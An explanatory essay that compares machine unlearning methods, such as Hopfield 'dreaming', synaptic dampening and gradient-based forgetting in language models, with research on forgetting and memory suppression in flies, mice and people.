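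In *The function of dream sleep* (1983), Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep removes unwanted patterns of activity from the cortex. They expected such patterns in any network that stores many associations in the same connections. An overloaded network may produce far-fetched associations, give the same few responses whatever the input, or respond to inputs that should have no effect. Crick and Mitchison compared these faults to fantasy, obsession and hallucination.

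*The function of dream sleep* proposes a remedy in which the sleeping brain cuts itself off from its usual inputs and outputs. The brain stem then stimulates the forebrain more or less at random, which tends to set off the unwanted patterns. Whatever pattern appears, a "reverse learning" mechanism weakens the synapses that supported it, whereas remembering the pattern would require strengthening them. Crick and Mitchison knew of no direct evidence for this mechanism, but REM sleep seemed to suit it because the cortex is then very active while the muscles are relaxed.

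John Hopfield and two colleagues had independently tried reverse learning in a model network, with no thought of dreams. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, describe a network of N neurons, each with a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. A symmetric matrix J holds the strengths of the connections. Neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total weighted input. Every update lowers the network's energy or leaves it unchanged:

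E(s) = −Σ_{i≠j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The network therefore settles into a valley of the energy, a state that no longer changes. To store a set of patterns ξ¹, …, ξᴾ, the network uses a Hebbian rule, written here with the scaling common in later work:

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ, with Jᵢᵢ = 0

This usually puts a valley at or near each pattern, as long as there aren't too many patterns. The network recalls a memory by starting from part of a pattern and settling into the whole.

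To unlearn, the network starts from a random state and settles into some stable state s\*. It then weakens that state a little:

J → J − (ε/N) s\*s\*ᵀ

The diagonal stays at zero, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. This update is the storage rule with its sign reversed and its strength much reduced. Physicists now often call the procedure "dreaming".

### Where false memories come from

Hopfield and colleagues describe a network of 16 neurons that stores three memories: "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". Eight neurons code the name and eight the colour, and the codes for white and black are exact opposites. The network also acquires a fourth stable state, "Walter, grey". When the name is Walter, the white and black memories push the colour neurons in opposite directions and cancel out, which leaves Harold's grey.

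Each real memory in this example has an energy of −13, and the false one has an energy of −9. One unlearning step changes the energy of any state by

ΔE = ε(Nm² − 1)

where m is the overlap between that state and s\*, equal to 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. "Walter, grey" has an overlap of 0.5 with each real memory. A step that weakens it raises its own energy by 15ε, but the energy of each real memory by only 3ε. With ε = 0.01, the false memory becomes unstable after 34 such steps, and the three real ones are still stable.

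Random starting states sometimes lead to false memories, so the procedure finds them without anyone having to identify them. Random starts also lead to real memories, most often the ones with the broadest valleys, so those weaken fastest. In a simulation with 32 neurons and five memories, about three times as many random starts initially led to the most accessible memory as to the least accessible. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and also reduced the total number of starts that led to false memories.

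Nobody chooses s\* in this procedure, which is the main difference from machine unlearning. To delete "Walter, white" on request, an owner would subtract that pattern's (1/N)ξξᵀ once, at full strength, as with the Paris fact in the small matrix.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, use the same kind of subtraction to delete data from image classifiers. Their models apply fixed features and fit the remaining weights from stored sums, so a record can be deleted by subtracting its share from those sums. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining up to rounding error. This approach lowers accuracy, and with hand-designed features the classifier reached only 49% on CIFAR-10. Deletion is even simpler in a modern Hopfield network, which keeps its patterns as separate entries. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026)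 notes that a removed entry no longer takes part in recall.

Dreaming complicates the subtraction. The states that a network visits while dreaming depend on everything it has stored, so some of the resulting changes reflect the memory that the owner wants to delete. Subtracting the original pattern would leave those changes in place, just as subtracting one logged update from a network trained by gradient descent leaves later updates in place.

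### Storage gains and the cost of dreaming too much

A network trained with the Hebbian rule can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Above that load, the patterns interfere so strongly that a large network loses all of them, not just the newest. An early abstract, *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories*, reported that unlearning substantially increases this limit, and later work has measured the increase.

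| Rule | Patterns per neuron | What counts as successful recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian storage | 0.14 | A few neurons may be wrong |
| Hebbian storage, then dreaming | 0.59 | Every stored pattern is perfectly stable |
| Hebbian storage, then dreaming | about 0.8 | Up to 2% of neurons may be wrong |
| Hebbian storage, then weakening the dominant direction | 0.55 | Every stored pattern is perfectly stable |
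| Hebbian storage minus average correlations | 0.27 | Theoretical estimate for one choice of settings |

The figures of 0.59 and 0.55 come from *Eigenvector dreaming* (Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues, 2023), which also explains why the procedure works. The explanation uses the eigenvectors of J, which are the patterns that J stretches without changing their direction, and their eigenvalues, which give the amount of stretch. In a Hebbian network, some directions have much larger eigenvalues than others because several memories happen to share them. Dreaming mostly lowers the largest eigenvalues and barely changes most of the eigenvectors, so no direction dominates the others. Benedetti and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing random dreams with a rule that directly weakens the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the network stored nearly as many patterns.

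Much of the benefit therefore comes from correcting for overlap between memories. ROME's factor C⁻¹ has a similar purpose, though it needs statistics about all the keys at once. Dreaming uses a local rule, in which each connection changes according to the two neurons it joins.

In *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) study a variant without dreams. It subtracts the estimated correlations between neurons' states in a network too noisy to settle into any memory. Their estimate of 0.27 depends on approximations, including one that treats this noise as strong.

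Dreaming for too long destroys the real memories as well. In simulations by Benedetti and colleagues, the stability of the weakest memory rises to a peak and then falls below zero. The best time to stop is before the peak, as soon as every memory is stable, because the network can then recover memories from more heavily damaged cues than at any other time. Finding this point requires checking the stored patterns, so the experimenter needs a list of them.

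In *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026) look for a version that needs less exact timing. They limit the strength of every connection, as must presumably be the case in biology. New memories then gradually displace old ones, and the network no longer loses everything at once. The limit reduces capacity, but dreaming restores some of it. At a load of 0.4 patterns per neuron, an extrapolation to very large networks gives 0.043 recalled patterns per neuron without dreaming and 0.139 with it.

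They also alternated dreaming with further learning. Without the limit on connection strength, this worked only when dreaming and learning had almost exactly equal effects. With the limit, a wide range of proportions worked, although too much dreaming still destroyed every memory. The wider range makes it more plausible that evolution could find a suitable balance.

### Does sleep work this way?

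These results show that reverse learning can help a simple network, as Crick and Mitchison confirmed when they repeated Hopfield's simulations. The results don't show that REM sleep uses reverse learning. Marinari and colleagues point out that the sleeping brain often replays activity from real experiences, and that many researchers think this strengthens memories. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) tries to include both effects in a model that reinforces real memories and removes false ones. The paper compares the reinforcement to slow-wave sleep and the removal to REM sleep.

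*Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* argues that real patterns the brain has imprinted too strongly, which could become obsessions, are a greater danger than false memories. Learning rules other than Hopfield's can store up to two patterns per neuron without overloading the network, so a brain that used one of them would have less need to remove false memories. Dreams would instead detect and weaken the overly strong patterns. This is closer to deleting a particular memory, but the network's own activity still selects the target.

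### How animals actively forget

Reverse learning uses the ordinary learning process with the sign changed. Since 2010, experiments on fruit flies have uncovered more specialised mechanisms for forgetting. Flies can learn to avoid an odour that came with an electric shock, and they store this memory in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. Yichun Shuai, Yi Zhong and colleagues showed in 2010 that blocking the protein Rac in mushroom body neurons made a memory that normally fades within hours last more than a day. Increasing Rac activity made the memory fade faster.

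Two years later, Jacob Berry, Ronald Davis and colleagues connected forgetting to dopamine. Certain dopamine neurons help a fly form the memory and keep firing afterwards. The flies remembered better when the team blocked the output of these neurons after training, and worse when it stimulated them. One dopamine receptor matters mainly for learning, and another contributes to forgetting. Later experiments linked the second receptor to Rac1, which reorganises the protein skeleton that gives a synapse its shape. Hayashi-Takagi's team used Rac1 for a similar purpose in mice when it shrank recently enlarged spines with light.

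Mammalian neurons can also weaken a synapse by removing AMPA receptors from its surface. These receptors respond to the transmitter glutamate, so the same signal has less effect when there are fewer of them. In 2016, Paola Virginia Migues, Oliver Hardt and colleagues gave rats a peptide that blocks this removal, and the rats remembered object locations they would otherwise have forgotten. Whole synapses can disappear too. In 2020, a team led by Chao Wang reported that microglia, the brain's immune cells, help eliminate synapses in mice, and that depleting these cells reduced how much the mice forgot about a place they had learned to fear.

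Receptor removal and synapse loss have simple counterparts in an artificial network, but the dopamine signal has no obvious one. In these experiments, the signal weakens recent memories in the background, and nothing in the results suggests that a fly directs it at a chosen memory. Berry and colleagues later found that sleep protects memories by reducing activity in the fly's dopamine neurons, which complicates Crick and Mitchison's proposal. The same kinds of experiment can test whether a memory lost through active forgetting can return.

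### Forsaken: a dopamine signal made of gradients

*Learn to Forget* presents a method called Forsaken, which starts with a trained classifier and the examples it should forget, 200 in most of the tests. The method also needs the classifier's outputs on similar data that the classifier never trained on, and less than 1% of the training data it should remember.

A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. Models are often more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. Forsaken repeatedly changes the weights until the outputs on the forget set, Υ, resemble the outputs on unseen data, 𝒫. At each step, a generator looks for a change μ (the "mask gradient") that lowers

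KL(Υ, 𝒫) + λω‖μ‖₁

KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. ‖μ‖₁ is the total size of the weight changes, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises them. The factor ω measures how sensitive the loss on the retained sample is to each weight, so changing a weight that other data depend on incurs a larger penalty.

The researchers measured success with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Their forgetting rate is the net drop in the number of examples the attack recognises, as a share of those it recognised before unlearning. In one test, they had trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on extra, out-of-place images, such as skirts labelled as birds. Before unlearning, the attack recognised 176 of the 200 extra images they chose to forget. Forsaken's forgetting rate of 98.3% corresponds to 173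 fewer recognised images, compared with 167 fewer for a model retrained without the 200.

| Data to forget | Retraining | Forsaken | Subtracting logged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images added to CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| Customer reviews added to film reviews | 94.4% | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 85.3% | 88.6% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 94.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% |

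Forsaken took about 16 seconds on the first task, while retraining took 18 minutes. Across the six tests with unrelated data, it was between 68 and 158 times faster than retraining. It reduced the classifier's accuracy on the first task by 3.3 percentage points. Without the penalty on weight changes, accuracy fell by 8.5 points. With a much stronger penalty, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, but the forgetting rate dropped to 79%.

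Forsaken had a higher forgetting rate than retraining in nine of the 11 comparisons in its paper, which presents this as an advantage. However, the formal aim of unlearning is to match a model that never saw the data, so a higher rate than retraining departs from that aim. A retrained model still classifies some of the removed examples confidently because they resemble others in its training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call removing more than retraining would "over-unlearning", which can itself be detected.

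They also prove that no score based on outputs alone, including a membership attack that queries the model, can show that a network has lost the information. For any such score, one can build a model that has identical outputs but keeps all the original features in a hidden layer. For example, deleting the output unit for "cat" from a classifier stops it from outputting "cat" but leaves its hidden layers unchanged. Forsaken changes far more than the output layer, so it may well remove some information, but its forgetting rate can't show how much.

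The biology had little influence on the algorithm. The paper compares the generator to a dopamine-releasing cell that gets feedback from engram cells, but most iterative training methods get such feedback, since each step depends on the current loss. Forsaken's generator is L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, applied to a loss that describes how outputs should look. It has no equivalent of Rac1 or of recently strengthened synapses, and it makes no separate attempt to find engram cells. The part that most affects which weights change, ω, comes from ordinary gradients on the retained data.

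### Forgetting neural networks: decay on a curve

Psychology had more influence on the next method. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in the nineteenth century how quickly he forgot lists of syllables, and found that he lost most of them soon after learning and the rest more slowly. Hatua, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning using Forgetting Neural Networks*, build a similar curve into a network by multiplying activity by a decay factor:

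φ(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is time, and a larger τ means slower forgetting. In the idealised version for a network with one hidden layer, φ multiplies both the activation of each hidden neuron and its outgoing weight, so the output at time t is φ²(t) times the original output. At t = τ, about 14% of the original output remains.

Uniform decay of this kind affects every input equally, including those the network should remember. It may not even change a classifier's answers, because multiplying all ten scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. Hatua and colleagues therefore also test versions in which neurons decay at different rates. They assign the rates by each neuron's activity, by its position in the layer or at random, or give special rates only to the 30 most active neurons.

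They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each training set had 50,000 images to retain and 10,000 to forget. The network went through five rounds, each with two passes through the training data for learning and four for unlearning. After each pass, the researchers measured accuracy on test images and ran a membership attack on the forget set. They accepted a network if its accuracy reached 95% and the attack scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 means the attack can't distinguish forgotten images from test images.

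Hatua and colleagues mark several points on Fashion-MNIST that met both conditions, while their baseline, a network given ordinary fine-tuning, met them on neither dataset. The published version, *Machine unlearning using forgetting neural networks* (2026), concludes that the method systematically removes information about the forget set, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The preprint's algorithm uses the forget set only in the attack, which helps decide when to stop, so the decay step does not target what the network learned from those 10,000 images.

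A general drop in memorisation could also explain the attack score. Membership attacks work best on networks that have memorised their training data, and Hatua and colleagues observe that repeated learning and unlearning reduces this memorisation. An attack could then fail on any training image, whether or not it was in the forget set. Running the same attack on the retained images would help to distinguish this general effect from selective forgetting.

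The team chose decay rates by trial and error to reproduce Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, and preferred the version that ranks neurons by activity partly because its results followed the curve most closely. But the curve describes how much a person remembers over time, without identifying the mechanism or explaining why one memory fades before another, so matching it is no evidence that the network forgot the right images. The method also resembles passive decay more than active forgetting, because the loss depends on elapsed time instead of a signal about a particular memory.

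### Pruning connections in a spiking network

A spiking neural network is closer to biology than a standard artificial one because its neurons communicate in brief pulses, as real neurons do. Each neuron adds up its inputs over time, fires when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. A connection strengthens or weakens depending on which of its two neurons fired first. *Machine unlearning in brain-inspired neural network paradigms* (Wang, Ying and Pan, 2024) proposes three ways to make such a network forget.

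The method first looks for neurons whose spikes correlate strongly with the unwanted data and connections that changed a lot while the network learned it. For each connection it needs the change ΔW, which is the weight after learning that data minus the weight before. It then makes three kinds of adjustment:

- Retraining subtracts αΔW from connections between the selected neurons.
- Pruning sets a connection to zero if the size of its change exceeds a threshold.
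- Threshold adjustment is meant to make neurons respond less to the unwanted data.

Suppose a connection had a weight of 0.5 before the network learned the unwanted data and 0.7 afterwards. Retraining with α = 1 returns it to 0.5. Pruning sets it to zero, which also removes whatever the original 0.5 did for other memories. Retraining is much more selective, but it needs a record of the weights from before and after the unwanted data, which is rarely available for a model trained on mixed data. It is similar to subtracting logged updates in an ordinary network and has the same weakness, which is that later learning may depend on the change being removed.

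The threshold rule has a problem of its own. As published, it is

ΔΘ = −γ Σₜ (S(t) − Ŝ(t))

where S is the neuron's actual firing, Ŝ the desired firing and γ a scaling factor. If the neuron fires too much, the sum is positive and, for positive γ, its threshold falls. That makes it fire more easily, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues intend. The minus sign may be a misprint. With the sign corrected, the rule would quieten the neuron without altering its connections, which makes it more like inhibition than synaptic weakening.

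Wang and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. They tested them on MNIST and on a set of readings from wearable sensors that record whether someone is walking, sitting or doing something else. In each case they removed either a random class or 10% of the examples. *Machine unlearning in brain-inspired neural network paradigms* gives these results for a membership attack on the forgotten data:

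| Forgotten data | Attack accuracy before | Attack accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% of examples | 90% | 88% |
| MNIST, one digit | 87% | 85% |
| Sensor data, 10% of examples | 95% | 92% |
| Sensor data, one activity | 93% | 89% |

If half of the examples in the attack came from the training data, guessing would score 50%. The attack still scored near 90%, so by its own measure the method removed very little. That score is good evidence that the outputs still depend on the forgotten examples, although even a score of 50% would not have proved erasure.

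The accuracy results are hard to interpret because the tables don't separate forgotten data from retained data. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.9% after the network unlearned 10% of MNIST, and rose from 69.1% to 74.8% after it unlearned one activity from the sensor data, but these changes could come from either kind of data. Some of the numbers also can't be right. After a final retraining stage on MNIST, precision is 0.908 and recall 0.902, but the F1 score, an average that must lie between them, is 0.975.

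The type of network and its learning rule come from biology, which also inspired the use of pruning and threshold changes. The method chooses its targets by comparing saved weights, a step not drawn from biology. Pruning the connections that changed most resembles Hayashi-Takagi's experiment on recently enlarged spines, but the spiking-network results include no comparable check that other learning survived.

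### Selective synaptic dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) also weakens individual connections, but chooses them by a statistical measure of importance. The method needs a trained model, the forget set and an estimate of how much each weight matters for the training data as a whole. It does not need a record of earlier weights or any further training.

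The measure comes from the Fisher information matrix, which natural gradient descent also uses. Selective synaptic dampening keeps only the diagonal, which gives each weight its own importance and ignores combinations of weights. Let fᵢ be the importance of weight θᵢ for the forget set, and dᵢ its importance for all the training data. The method changes a weight only if fᵢ is more than α times dᵢ. It then replaces the weight with

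θᵢ × min(λdᵢ/fᵢ, 1)

The number α controls how many weights change, and λ controls how much they shrink. Suppose α = 5 and λ = 1. A weight that is ten times as important for the forget set as for the data overall falls to a tenth of its value, and one that is only twice as important does not change.

In the small matrix that stored Paris and Brussels, suppressing Paris also weakens Brussels. For a linear layer with squared error, a weight's importance is the average square of the input it multiplies. The France cue, (1, 0), gives the first column of W an importance of 1 for the forget set. The column's average importance over France and Belgium is 0.68. With α and λ both equal to 1, the method multiplies that column by 0.68. Recall of Paris falls from 1 to 0.68, and recall of Brussels falls to 0.88, because both facts use the column.

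Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces Paris to 0.07, but it also reduces Brussels to 0.66, almost the same damage as blocking the France cue. Raising α to 2 leaves Brussels unchanged, but then no weight is selected for shrinking, so Paris doesn't change either. A real network has many more weights, and some may matter almost entirely for the forget set. If so, the method can shrink them with little damage to other knowledge. But if the knowledge to be forgotten is spread across shared weights, no choice of α and λ can remove it without damaging other knowledge.

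An earlier method, Fisher forgetting, added random noise to weights in proportion to their relative importance for the forget set. The 2023 paper reports that dampening is much faster and protects performance on the retain set much better, partly because it uses strict criteria to select which weights to change. It also acknowledges that methods with further training performed best at the time. The paper uses membership attacks as a key measure of success, so the limits Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved also apply here.

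Calculating the Fisher diagonal usually requires the correct label for each example. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) replace the diagonal with a label-free measure of how sensitive the size of the model's output is to each weight. They found this method competitive with the best existing ones on two image classifiers, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer.

The word "synaptic" in the method's name refers to the weights. The rule for choosing which weights to shrink is statistical and doesn't depend on the analogy with the brain, but shrinking some connections and leaving their neighbours alone is a fair counterpart of weakening selected synapses. Unlike pruning, which sets weights to zero, the method preserves information about their old values. A weight reduced to a tenth keeps its sign, and anyone who knows the factor can recover its original size.

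## Inhibiting recall while the trace remains

Unlike weakening a connection, which alters the stored trace, inhibition can leave the trace intact and counteract its effect, so the memory is inaccessible for as long as the inhibition lasts. People can inhibit recall on purpose, and brains also seem to do it automatically. A few researchers have built inhibition into artificial networks, and others have produced it accidentally while trying to erase knowledge.

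### The Think/No-Think task

Michael Anderson and Collin Green devised the Think/No-Think task in 2001 to find out what happens to a memory when someone repeatedly refuses to recall it. They adapted it from experiments on movement, in which people respond to one signal and hold back at another. Nardo and Anderson (2024), in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, describe three phases:

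1. People learn pairs of items, often words, so that the first item (the cue) brings the second (the target) to mind.
2. They see most of the cues again, many times over. For some cues they recall the target. For others they look at the cue but keep the target out of mind.
3. They try to recall every target, including the ones they suppressed.

The cues left out of the middle phase provide a baseline. People learned those pairs at the same time as the others, so ordinary forgetting should affect both sets equally. If people recall the suppressed targets less often than the baseline targets, suppression probably caused the difference.

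Suppression usually reduces recall only modestly. In one experiment from *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?* (2015), people recalled 83.2% of baseline words and 74.9% of suppressed words. The paper gives the typical drop in such studies as 6 to 9%. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, recall fell from 95% to 89.7%. An unlearning method would count as a failure if the model could still answer three quarters of the forbidden questions.

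The final test can also use a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter "r" for the target "roach". If people forget only with the original cue, suppression may have weakened just the link between cue and target, but if they also forget with the new cue, it has probably affected the target itself. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reports that forgetting usually appears in both tests but is less robust with the new cue. Rewording a question serves a similar purpose in tests of unlearning.

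Researchers have published more than a hundred studies using the task. Most found the effect, and about a dozen did not. Nardo and Anderson cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which the effect was 0.66 standard deviations in healthy people told to block the target directly, and 0.17 in people with psychological disorders or related traits. They call the first figure large, whereas Niczyporuk concludes from two meta-analyses that the effect is small to moderate. One preregistered online replication found almost no effect, though the same researchers later found it in a laboratory with the same procedure. In 2024, a group of supporters and sceptics was testing about 4,000 people from 21 countries. Its result should carry more weight than a review by one of the task's inventors.

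The forgetting may not last. In versions of the task that use people's own life events, researchers found an effect immediately but not a few months or a year later. By then, practicing recall had also stopped helping, so the result doesn't prove that suppressed memories came back. But it leaves little reason to think that a session of suppression erases anything.

Other research had suggested that suppression backfires, because people who try not to think about a white bear often report more thoughts about it afterwards than people who never tried. Niczyporuk reports that this rebound was no longer statistically significant after a recent meta-analysis corrected for a bias among small studies.

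### Prefrontal control and the amnesic shadow

When people suppress a target, brain scans show more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, mainly on the right, and less in the hippocampus. Activity in both regions predicts how much a person forgets. The prefrontal response is strongest when an unwanted memory has just intruded, which suggests that it reacts to failures of control. Nardo and Anderson also write that people with more GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, in the hippocampus forget more successfully and show stronger prefrontal control.

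The prefrontal cortex probably inhibits recall by recruiting inhibitory neurons inside the hippocampus, but most of the evidence is correlational. Nobody has labelled the cells of a single human memory and observed them stop firing.

If suppression reduces activity throughout the hippocampus, it should also impair unrelated memories that the hippocampus is processing at the time. Anderson and colleagues tested this with 381 students, as Scientific American's *Can We Learn How to Forget?* reported in 2016. Between trials, the students sometimes saw odd pictures, such as a peacock in a car park. They later recalled about 40% fewer of these pictures when they had been suppressing words just before or after seeing them than when they had been recalling words. The researchers call this the amnesic shadow. The 40% figure compares suppression with active recall, so it doesn't show how far suppression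 lowers memory below its normal level.

People can also avoid a memory by thinking of something else. This thought substitution causes a similar amount of forgetting, but hippocampal activity stays the same or rises. The unlearning methods gradient ascent and preference optimisation differ in a similar way. Equal scores on a forgetting test therefore don't imply the same mechanism in people or networks.

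### Inhibition that balances a memory

Inhibition can also develop without an intention to forget. In a 2017 paper, Helen Barron and colleagues argued for inhibitory engrams. They proposed that inhibition matching a memory's excitation keeps the memory dormant until something lifts the inhibition.

A learning rule that Tim Vogels and colleagues proposed in 2011 could produce such a copy. In simplified form, it changes the strength w of an inhibitory connection by

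Δw = η x (y − ρ)

where x is the activity of the inhibitory neuron, y the activity of the neuron it inhibits, ρ the level at which that neuron normally fires, and η the learning rate. Suppose a cue drives a neuron at its normal level of 4, and learning raises the excitation to 10. Because y is now above ρ, the inhibition grows until it subtracts 6 and the neuron fires at 4 again. From outside, it looks as if nothing has been learned. The extra excitation is still there, however, and reducing the inhibition would reveal it.

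Barron's team had found evidence of this in people a year earlier. Participants learned to associate pairs of images, and a brain scan detected the new associations in the cortex. The signal then faded, but it returned when the researchers applied a weak electric current that lowered GABA in that area. This is good evidence that a cortical association can lie dormant under inhibition, but it isn't an example of forgetting, because the participants could recall the pairs throughout.

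### Cells that drive forgetting

In the balancing account, inhibition grows in response to a memory's own activity. Yi Zhong's group at Tsinghua University, which earlier linked the protein Rac to forgetting in flies, now reports that mice have separate cells for forgetting. *Identification of an engram ensemble mediating memory forgetting* (2026) describes two groups of neurons in the dentate gyrus that learning recruits. Reactivating the group marked by the gene *Fos* promotes recall, while reactivating the group that depends on the gene *Npas4* drives forgetting.

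When the researchers changed the activity of the forgetting cells, reactivation of the memory cells shifted in the opposite direction. The balance between the two groups of cells determined the outcome, which ranged from full recall to complete forgetting.

Zhong's group concludes that the learned information remains undisturbed, because the changes act on the forgetting cells. Rac1 also influences those cells' activity, so it could cause forgetting without dismantling the connections that hold the memory. The group also traced memory problems in mouse models of Alzheimer's disease and autism mainly to the forgetting cells. If the same holds in people, some memories that seem lost to disease may only be inaccessible.

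### A layer of inhibitory units

In *Learning by Active Forgetting for Neural Networks*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2021) explicitly add inhibition to an artificial network by inserting a "forgetting layer" between two ordinary layers. Its inhibitory units can block the output of the ordinary units before it reaches the next layer.

Two kinds of competition determine which units stay open. A softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, makes the inhibitory units compete so that only the strong ones stay active. The inhibitory units also weaken one another directly, as neighbouring neurons do in the brain (lateral inhibition). In early trials the softmax blocked the gradients that training needs, so the team added a shortcut that carries the ordinary units' output around the forgetting layer.

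Inhibition starts at a middling level and rises during training, until most of the gates have closed. To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues use

s = [1 − (Σ rᵢ/N)² / (Σ rᵢ²/N)] × (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of units in a layer and rᵢ is how often unit i is active across the test images. The score is 0 if every unit is active equally often. If only one unit in a hundred is ever active, it is about 0.98. Networks with the forgetting layer scored much higher than ordinary ones.

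On Fashion-MNIST, with a network much larger than the task needed, the layer raised test accuracy by nearly 13%. It also concentrated the network's knowledge in a few units. Removing almost 80% of the units, starting with the least important, reduced accuracy by less than 10%, while removing under 5%, starting with the most important, made performance collapse.

Such a network would be easy to prune but difficult to edit selectively. When the team removed the most important units from a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier stopped recognising almost every category. Those units mattered to the whole task, so silencing them could not remove one category and spare the others. Peng and colleagues were trying to improve learning, and their layer does not use a forget set. Selective removal would need gates that affect only one subject, as Zhong's forgetting cells appear to affect only one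 memory.

### Unlearning as a blur

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, compare their method with the Think/No-Think task directly. They look for a model f that minimises

(1 − λ) C + λ I(S′; Z)

C is a penalty that rises as the model loses useful information, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. When the goal is to remove particular records, Z is a hidden label that indicates whether data came from the retain set alone or from a mixture of the retain and forget sets. S′ is whatever an auditor examines, such as the model's outputs. The mutual information I(S′; Z) measures how much S′ reveals about Z.

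If the two sources are equally likely, an auditor who can always identify the source has the maximum information, ln 2, or about 0.69. One who is right 75% of the time for each source has about 0.13, and one who can only guess has none. Lowering this information makes the forgotten records harder to detect.

Xu and Strohmer call the two terms "blur" and "reinforce". Repeated suppression blurs a memory by making it less accessible, and practicing recall reinforces the knowledge a person wants to keep. The comparison with human memory helps explain why the method has two terms and why success depends on what an observer can infer. It doesn't explain how the network forgets, since the formula has no equivalent of a prefrontal signal or an inhibitory neuron.

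The goals also differ. The Think/No-Think task tests whether people recall suppressed words less often than untouched ones. Xu and Strohmer want the forgotten records to leave no mark, so unusually poor performance on them would count as a failure. An auditor can run their test with only the released model and the original data, which is more practical than needing a retrained model for comparison. But if the auditor sees only outputs, the result Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved still applies, and the hidden layers may retain information that no longer appears in the outputs.

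### How gradient steps create an inhibitor

Unlearning can produce inhibition even when the method isn't designed to. Suppose two neurons connect to a network's score for the answer "Paris". One stores the fact and has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it adds 4 to the score. The other is active on all kinds of text and has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0, so it adds nothing.

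Gradient steps on the outgoing weights now lower the score to 0. The gradient for each weight equals its neuron's activation, so the second weight changes twice as fast as the first. The weights end at 3.2 and −1.6.

| | Neuron that stores the fact | Neuron active on all text | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After gradient steps | 3.2 | −3.2 | 0 |
| After erasing the fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

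The gradient steps leave 80% of the fact's contribution in place and cancel that remainder with a neuron unrelated to Paris, so the output is the same as if the fact had been erased. This resembles an inhibitory engram, except that the gradient steps act mostly on whichever neurons are most active.

The more facts there are to remove, the more training can favour suppressing them over erasing them. Suppose a model stores a hundred facts about one subject, each in its own weight of 1. Erasing them all means setting a hundred weights to zero. If the model already has a unit that detects the subject, a single connection of −1 from that unit could cancel every answer. Training that limits movement away from the original weights would favour the single connection, and so would a retain set that never mentions the subject.

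### Spurious unlearning neurons

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for inhibitors of this kind in language models with about 3 billion weights. They call them "spurious unlearning neurons". The main test removed facts about celebrities, such as the country someone comes from. For each neuron, the team calculated

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P the probability of the answer. A positive A means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means it opposes it. Erasure should reduce the positive values, while hiding should make the negative values larger. With most of the widely used methods they tested, the negative values grew more than the positive ones shrank.

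This measure has a weakness, because a neuron's effect on a probability depends on how certain the model is. With a softmax output, the effect is proportional to P(1 − P). If P falls from 95% to 33%, this factor rises from about 0.05 to 0.22. Every attribution would grow more than fourfold, even if each neuron contributed as much to the answer's score as before. The positive values would not shrink and the negative ones would become more negative, which is the pattern that Yang and colleagues interpret as inhibition. They also report, with some surprise, that positive values rose after one of the methods, which greater uncertainty could partly explain.

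A separate test supports their conclusion. The team translated the model's internal state at each layer into a preference between the right answer and a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the fact should prefer the right answer half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the model preferred the right answer only about 20% of the time in some later layers. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it still has information about which answer is right.

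The inhibitors appeared mainly in the query and key matrices of attention, where Yang and colleagues think they cut the connections between words that the model needs for recall. AI Engram's edits also worked best in the query, key and gate matrices. This adds to the suspicion that those edits partly block access to a fact the model still stores.

To prevent hiding, Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the unlearning loss L:

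L + λ Σᵢ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ‖Aᵢ(previous step) − Aᵢ(current step)‖

The first sum covers only neurons with negative attributions, and the second covers the questions and answers in the forget set. The penalty discourages changes in these neurons' influence at each step. In the example above, a strong penalty would hold the second neuron's contribution near zero, so the score could fall only if the weight that stores the fact shrank. The penalty leaves existing inhibition in place because the model may need it for ordinary language.

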